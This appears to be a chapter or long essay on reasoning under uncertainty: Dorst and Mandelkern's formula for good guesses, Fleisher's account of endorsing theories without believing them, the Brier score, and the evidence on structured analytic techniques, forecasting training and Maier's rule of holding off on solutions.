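Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that people who guess have two conflicting aims. They want to be right, and they want to be informative by ruling out as many possibilities as they can. In the main example, Latif has offers from four law schools, and nobody knows which he prefers. Of past applicants with the same offers, 38% chose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% New York University (NYU). "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both sensible guesses. "Yale or Stanford" would be a strange guess, and so would "not Yale", even though it is 62% likely to be true.

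Dorst and Mandelkern explain this with a formula for the expected value of a guess:

value = P × J^Q

P is the chance that the guess is true. Q is the share of possible answers it rules out, which is 3/4 for "Yale" and 1/2 for "Yale or Harvard". J measures how much the guesser cares about being informative, starting at 1 for someone who doesn't care at all. A false guess has a value of zero. The table shows the value of four guesses at different levels of J.

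| Guess | P | Q | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who doesn't care about being informative should say only that Latif will go to one of the four schools. As J, the weight given to informativeness, rises, the best guess narrows to three schools, then to two, and above about 10.25 to Yale alone. "Yale or Stanford" is never the best guess, because "Yale or Harvard" rules out as many schools and is more likely to be true. "Not Yale" is a worse guess than "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" for the same reason. But if the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, there are only two possible answers, and "no" is the better guess.

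People seem to guess roughly in this way. When they guess the colour of a ball drawn from a box with nine balls of one colour and one each of three others, most name only the most common colour. When the four colours have six, three, two and one balls, about half of people name one colour and half name two. According to the formula, naming a single colour is best for the first box if J is above about 1.5, but for the second box only if J is above about 5.

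Two people can therefore make different guesses from the same evidence without disagreeing about the odds. If one says "Yale" and the other says "Yale or Harvard", they may differ only in how much they value a precise answer. The theory sets no upper limit on this value, J, so no guess counts as too bold. That seems right for guesses, but Dorst and Mandelkern also favour Holguín's view that beliefs are best guesses. On that view, a person could reasonably believe that Latif will go to Yale just because they want a precise answer, while thinking that he probably won't. This is a good reason to distinguish opinions from guesses.

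The formula may also explain why detailed stories are attractive. Suppose Ruth thinks that if a squirrel made the noise, there is a 70% chance that it came in by a loose tile. "A squirrel that came in by a loose tile" is then less likely than "a squirrel", but it answers two questions instead of one. The formula makes it the better guess whenever J is above about 4.2. People sometimes rate a detailed claim as *more probable* than a vaguer claim that it includes, which is called the conjunction fallacy. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that these people are judging which claim is the better guess.

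A wish to be informative can also make people say more than they can support. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers would be. Someone who knows little about a battle may be sure only that it took place between 1500 and 1900, which is too wide a range to be informative, while any narrower range would feel like a guess. People in this position often gave answers they weren't confident about, although they could have been vaguer. They could avoid the problem when "don't know" was also an option.

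### Defending a theory without believing it

Scientists and philosophers sometimes spend years working on a theory they think is probably false. Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement in *A Defense of Endorsement*. A researcher who endorses a theory asserts it, defends it against critics, uses it as a premise and plans research around it. The researcher must think the theory might be true, but can put its probability well below one half. Endorsement is a kind of acceptance, but researchers endorse a theory for the sake of inquiry, whereas Ruth shook the ladder because she was afraid of falling.

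Some reasons to work on a theory come from the theory itself. It may be easy to test, or it may suggest useful analogies, as John Dalton's atomic theory did when chemists pictured atoms as billiard balls. Other reasons depend on what other researchers are doing. Suppose two researchers both have a credence of 0.7 in theory A and 0.3 in theory B. If a theory is true, one person working on it has a 50% chance of proving it, and two people have a 60% chance. If both work on A, their chance of proving the true theory is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If they take one theory each, it is (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.5), or 50%. One of them should therefore work on B, even though both consider it unlikely.

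In an earlier paper, *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher invents a researcher called Ellie who does this. She defends a theory about animal signals and even says it is the right one, but she doesn't believe it. Fleisher's real example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when most experts were sure they didn't. They risked their reputations and turned out to be right. The example is weaker than it looks, because Marshall and Warren may have believed their theory, and people rarely hear about researchers who took the same risk and were wrong.

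One objection is that endorsement is insincere. Suppose a philosopher tells a conference that a theory of knowledge is correct, then privately admits that she is only 40% confident in it. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson calls this spineless. Others complain that people who assert something imply that they believe it.

Fleisher replies that researchers make two kinds of assertion. They expect listeners to believe them when they report the result of an experiment, but to argue with them when they take a side on a disputed question, and everyone involved knows this. On his view, sincerity means not intending to deceive, so the philosopher is sincere as long as her audience understands what she is doing. He also thinks she is right to drop the theory when she leaves the conference, and that she should rely on her credences if she has to place a bet or advise a government.

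This reply works for a conference but not for the wider public. A newspaper reader who sees "Philosopher says theory is correct" will assume the philosopher believes it. Fleisher admits that such confusion will sometimes happen, and he wants researchers to distinguish more clearly between debates among themselves and statements to outsiders. In ordinary conversation hardly anyone makes this distinction. If Ruth tells her guest that it was the pipe, he will think she has an opinion, so she should say she is only testing the idea.

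People who keep defending a theory may also come to believe it. International debating competitions allow a good test of this because the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to defend and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it remained after debaters had heard an hour of arguments from both sides, and also when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

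Because the debaters were assigned sides at random, their earlier views can't explain the difference. Fleisher describes how a rational researcher would behave, so the finding doesn't refute him, but it suggests his advice is hard to follow. A researcher who has defended one theory for ten years has had much longer than a debater to talk herself into it. Before she starts defending a theory, she could write down her credence in it, then check later whether it has risen more than the new evidence justifies.

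### Scoring a probability

Writing down a credence also makes it possible to check how good it was. The usual measure for this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no claim, the score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. It is a penalty, so lower scores are better. (Some researchers use a version with scores twice as high.)

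Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. The table shows the penalty for four possible statements about it.

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The second row, for example, comes from (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. The accurate statement does best. Exaggerating to 0.9 does no better than saying 0.5, and a flat "yes" does worse than either.

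The same holds for any probability. If p is the true chance and q is the stated probability, the expected penalty works out as follows:

1. p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
2. = p − 2pq + q²
3. = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term in the last line depends only on how uncertain the claim is, and the speaker can't change it. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so people can expect to do best by stating exactly the credence they have. This wouldn't be true if the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square. Someone with a credence of 0.7 would then expect a penalty of (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.42, for saying 0.7, but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

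The formula also shows when a flat verdict is better than an answer of 0.5. Someone who says "yes" has an expected penalty of 1 − p, while someone who says 0.5 always has a penalty of 0.25. "Yes" is therefore better only when p is above 0.75, the same threshold as in a test where a wrong answer loses three times as much as a right one earns. Similarly, "no" is better only when p is below 0.25. A flat verdict never does better than an accurate probability.

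Few people track how accurate everyday predictions and guesses turn out to be. Listeners who never learn the outcome may reward a confident "yes", as the experiments on advisers showed. The Brier score can only be used for questions that will eventually have a clear answer. A person who is 70% sure why two celebrities separated will probably never get to score that estimate. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it is only fair to compare people who answered the same ones.

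### Questions that give no basis for a number

Some people object that a probability can be as unfounded as an opinion. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes said there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability of things such as the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead. The student in McGrath's example, who has just opened his first neuroscience textbook, is in a similar position.

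When someone who knows nothing divides their confidence equally, the result depends on how they list the possibilities. If Ruth considers "an animal" and "something else", she will give the animal 1/2. If she considers an animal, a pipe and the wind, she will give it 1/3. If she then divides animals into squirrels, mice and birds, she will give them 3/5 in total, even though she knows no more about the noise than before.

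She could instead use a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8, to admit that her evidence doesn't support any single number. Elga objects to ranges with an example of two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. The first bet is worth taking if the credence is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, so a person with a single credence will always want at least one. But a person with a range from 0.1 to 0.8 seems free to turn down both, one after the other, and so miss the certain $5.

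Elga's example shows that people may need a single number to make good decisions, but not that their evidence supports one. Two people can both say 0.5, one about a fair coin and the other about a claim in neuroscience, but the person judging the neuroscience claim should expect to change that number a great deal after reading a chapter on the subject. Saying how easily a number might change gives listeners most of the information a range would, and the number can still be scored for accuracy. But if someone can't list the possible answers or imagine what would count as evidence for them, a number adds nothing, and it is better to suspend judgement and say why.

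### Keeping several hypotheses in play

The geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended in 1890 that scientists work with several hypotheses at once. He thought that a scientist who has only one comes to love it as a parent loves a child, and then looks for facts that support it. A scientist with several should find it easier to treat them all fairly. Chamberlin added that several explanations can be partly right. Rivers, glaciers and the sinking of the earth's crust may all have helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, and a geologist who looked for a single cause would get the wrong answer.

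Chamberlin relied on his experience and did not test the method. The best support for it is indirect. Family doctors were more accurate when Kostopoulou and colleagues gave them a list of possible diagnoses at the start, and Ruth made her mistake about the scratching noise because her list was too short. But those doctors received a good list from somebody else. A person who tries to think of five hypotheses unaided may produce one that is serious and four that are easy to dismiss.

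Psychologists have tested a simpler version, considering the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People normally find more faults in whichever study disagrees with them. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not help. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told people to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Someone who doesn't know they are biased will think they are already being fair, but they can still follow this more precise instruction.

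Later tests of the technique have had less consistent results. It can also backfire if people try to list too many alternatives. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to think of ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten then saw the actual outcome as *more* inevitable, apparently because they found the task difficult and concluded that there weren't many alternatives. Looking for one or two good reasons against a hypothesis may therefore work better than trying to make a long list.

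### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies turned Chamberlin's idea into a formal procedure. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation. Its main steps are:

1. The analyst lists all the hypotheses across the top of a table and the pieces of evidence down the side.
2. In each cell, the analyst rates how well the evidence fits the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
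3. The analyst removes evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
4. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.

The first two steps make it harder to forget an alternative, but the last is difficult to defend. Suppose hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The procedure favours B because it ignores everything that supports A. But suppose the first four pieces of evidence are each four times as likely if A is true, and the last is ten times as likely if B is true. If A and B started out equally likely, the odds should now be 256 to 10 in favour of A.

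*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the procedure on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, were trained in the procedure and then used it, while the other half worked in their own way. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also knew how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these features the man had. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the features as independent within each tribe, and got 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

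The analysts who used the procedure were off by an average of 0.26 for each tribe, and the others by 0.21. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the procedure helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but on average they added up to 1.77 for analysts who used the procedure and 1.54 for the others. Training made analysts much better at recognising which features were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

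Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only about 0.135, and one who repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by about 0.095. This suggests that the analysts' main problem was combining the evidence, and the procedure gives no correct method for doing that. It doesn't show that analysts should ignore evidence, since few real cases come with exact percentages for every feature.

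The trial also provides little evidence about whether the table itself is useful. The analysts' notes showed that 80% of those working in their own way had drawn up a similar table without being told to. Most of the trained analysts did not follow the rule about counting only negative ratings.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to make the task more realistic. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist, from evidence that included vague terms such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. Those who used the procedure were no more consistent than those who didn't. The experiment did not test whether their judgements were right. Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 study by Martha Whitesmith in which the procedure did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency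 to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

Mandel and colleagues mention a 2017 review in which Stephen Coulthart judged the procedure effective, though they consider the studies behind that verdict too small or badly controlled. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* looked at a limited sample of intelligence reports and found that the minority using structured techniques of this general kind covered a broader range of possible outcomes, which is part of what Heuer wanted. But the analysts who chose to use such techniques may have been more thorough anyway, and a broader report is not necessarily more accurate.

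Mandel and colleagues had more success with simple arithmetic. If an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 1.2, and subtracting 0.05 from each brings it down to 1. Corrections of this kind reduced the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected figures from all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, and most of the benefit of averaging came from combining just two or three people. Much of this gain came from cancelling out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' figures also made the ranking of the four hypotheses more accurate, which averaging random numbers did not. Both methods require analysts to report probabilities rather than only a verdict.

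### Training people to judge better

Training in probability has a better record than Heuer's procedure. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on a four-year series of tournaments in which people forecast world events. Some forecasters received less than an hour of training in how to avoid common errors of judgement. Their Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were consistently 6% to 11% lower than those of untrained forecasters.

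That gain is modest, but large for an hour of training, and practice brought further improvement. The tournaments are relevant to open questions because nobody could look up the answers. However, people who enter them presumably want to be accurate, and they know they will be scored. It is less clear that an hour of training would change how people talk about a stranger's motives over dinner.

The results for training in general are similar. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues found 54 randomised trials, with 10,941 participants, of educational training meant to reduce errors such as confirmation bias. On average, the training made people slightly less likely to make these errors. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than about 60% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

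### Holding back an answer or writing one down early

The psychologist Norman Maier thought that groups go wrong by proposing solutions too soon. Once people suggest a solution, they become attached to it, and the discussion turns into an argument about the suggestions already made. Maier's rule was that nobody may propose a solution until the group has discussed the problem as thoroughly as it can. Yudkowsky's *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* quotes a 1988 book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that describes how Maier tested the rule.

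The participants played three assembly-line workers and their foreman. The workers took turns at three jobs of different difficulty, mainly because the most capable worker hated being bored. An expert had calculated that productivity would rise by 20% if each worker did only the job that suited them best. Groups without the rule immediately began to argue about productivity versus freedom from boredom. Groups with the rule were much more likely to find a compromise, in which the two more capable workers swapped jobs and the third kept the easiest one. This raised productivity by 19%.

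Dawes doesn't say how large the difference between the groups was. The task also had a clever solution that people could miss if they took sides, whereas most open questions about facts have no compromise answer. Ruth, for example, can't find a compromise between a pipe and a squirrel as the source of the noise. Dawes used the rule with his own groups and thought it helped, but admitted he had no objective way to tell.

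Yudkowsky extends the rule to individuals and recommends putting off even *thinking* of an answer. He suspects that once people can guess what they will decide, they have usually decided already. As evidence he mentions 24 people facing a choice, who gave an average probability of 66% to the option they expected to take. Only one chose the other option, when about eight would have if the estimates had been accurate. But these people were predicting their own decisions, and someone can be set on a choice and still be open to evidence about a fact. It also seems doubtful that people can stop hypotheses from occurring to them, since doctors begin to form them within minutes of meeting a patient. One of Yudkowsky's readers describes more practical advice from a training course, which was to write early ideas down, use them to examine the problem further, and judge them only once there is enough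 information.

Another approach is to write down an answer early and then attack it. One blogger who investigates unfamiliar topics this way first reads only the one to three most prominent works on a claim, then writes a bold defence of whichever answer seems right. The blogger lists the defence's weaknesses, researches the most important one, and revises the answer or switches sides. After many rounds, other people read a draft and look for more mistakes.

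One of these investigations began with the hypothesis that human life has steadily improved throughout history. The blogger soon tried arguing the reverse, that hunter-gatherers got important things right that later societies lost, and eventually rejected both versions. Writing early helps mainly by giving the reading a purpose. A question about all of history contains hundreds of smaller questions, too many for anyone to study, but a writer who has written down a claim can see which of them could overturn it.

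No experiment seems to have compared this method with Maier's rule, and there is good reason to worry that the method could bias people who use it. People who named a suspect halfway through O'Brien's police file read the rest less fairly, and the debaters came to believe what they had to defend. But O'Brien's participants showed less bias when they also considered why their suspect might be innocent, and the blogger's method requires a similar step in every round. The risk is probably greatest for people who publish the first draft, or who skip the list of weaknesses because the draft sounds convincing.

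The two methods also conflict less than they seem to. Maier worried about people becoming attached to a proposal in front of others, but a private draft commits the writer to very little. If Ruth had written "a pipe" on a notepad when she heard the scratching, and then written down what was wrong with that answer, she might have noticed that pipes seldom scratch. That would have given her a reason to look beyond her list of causes.
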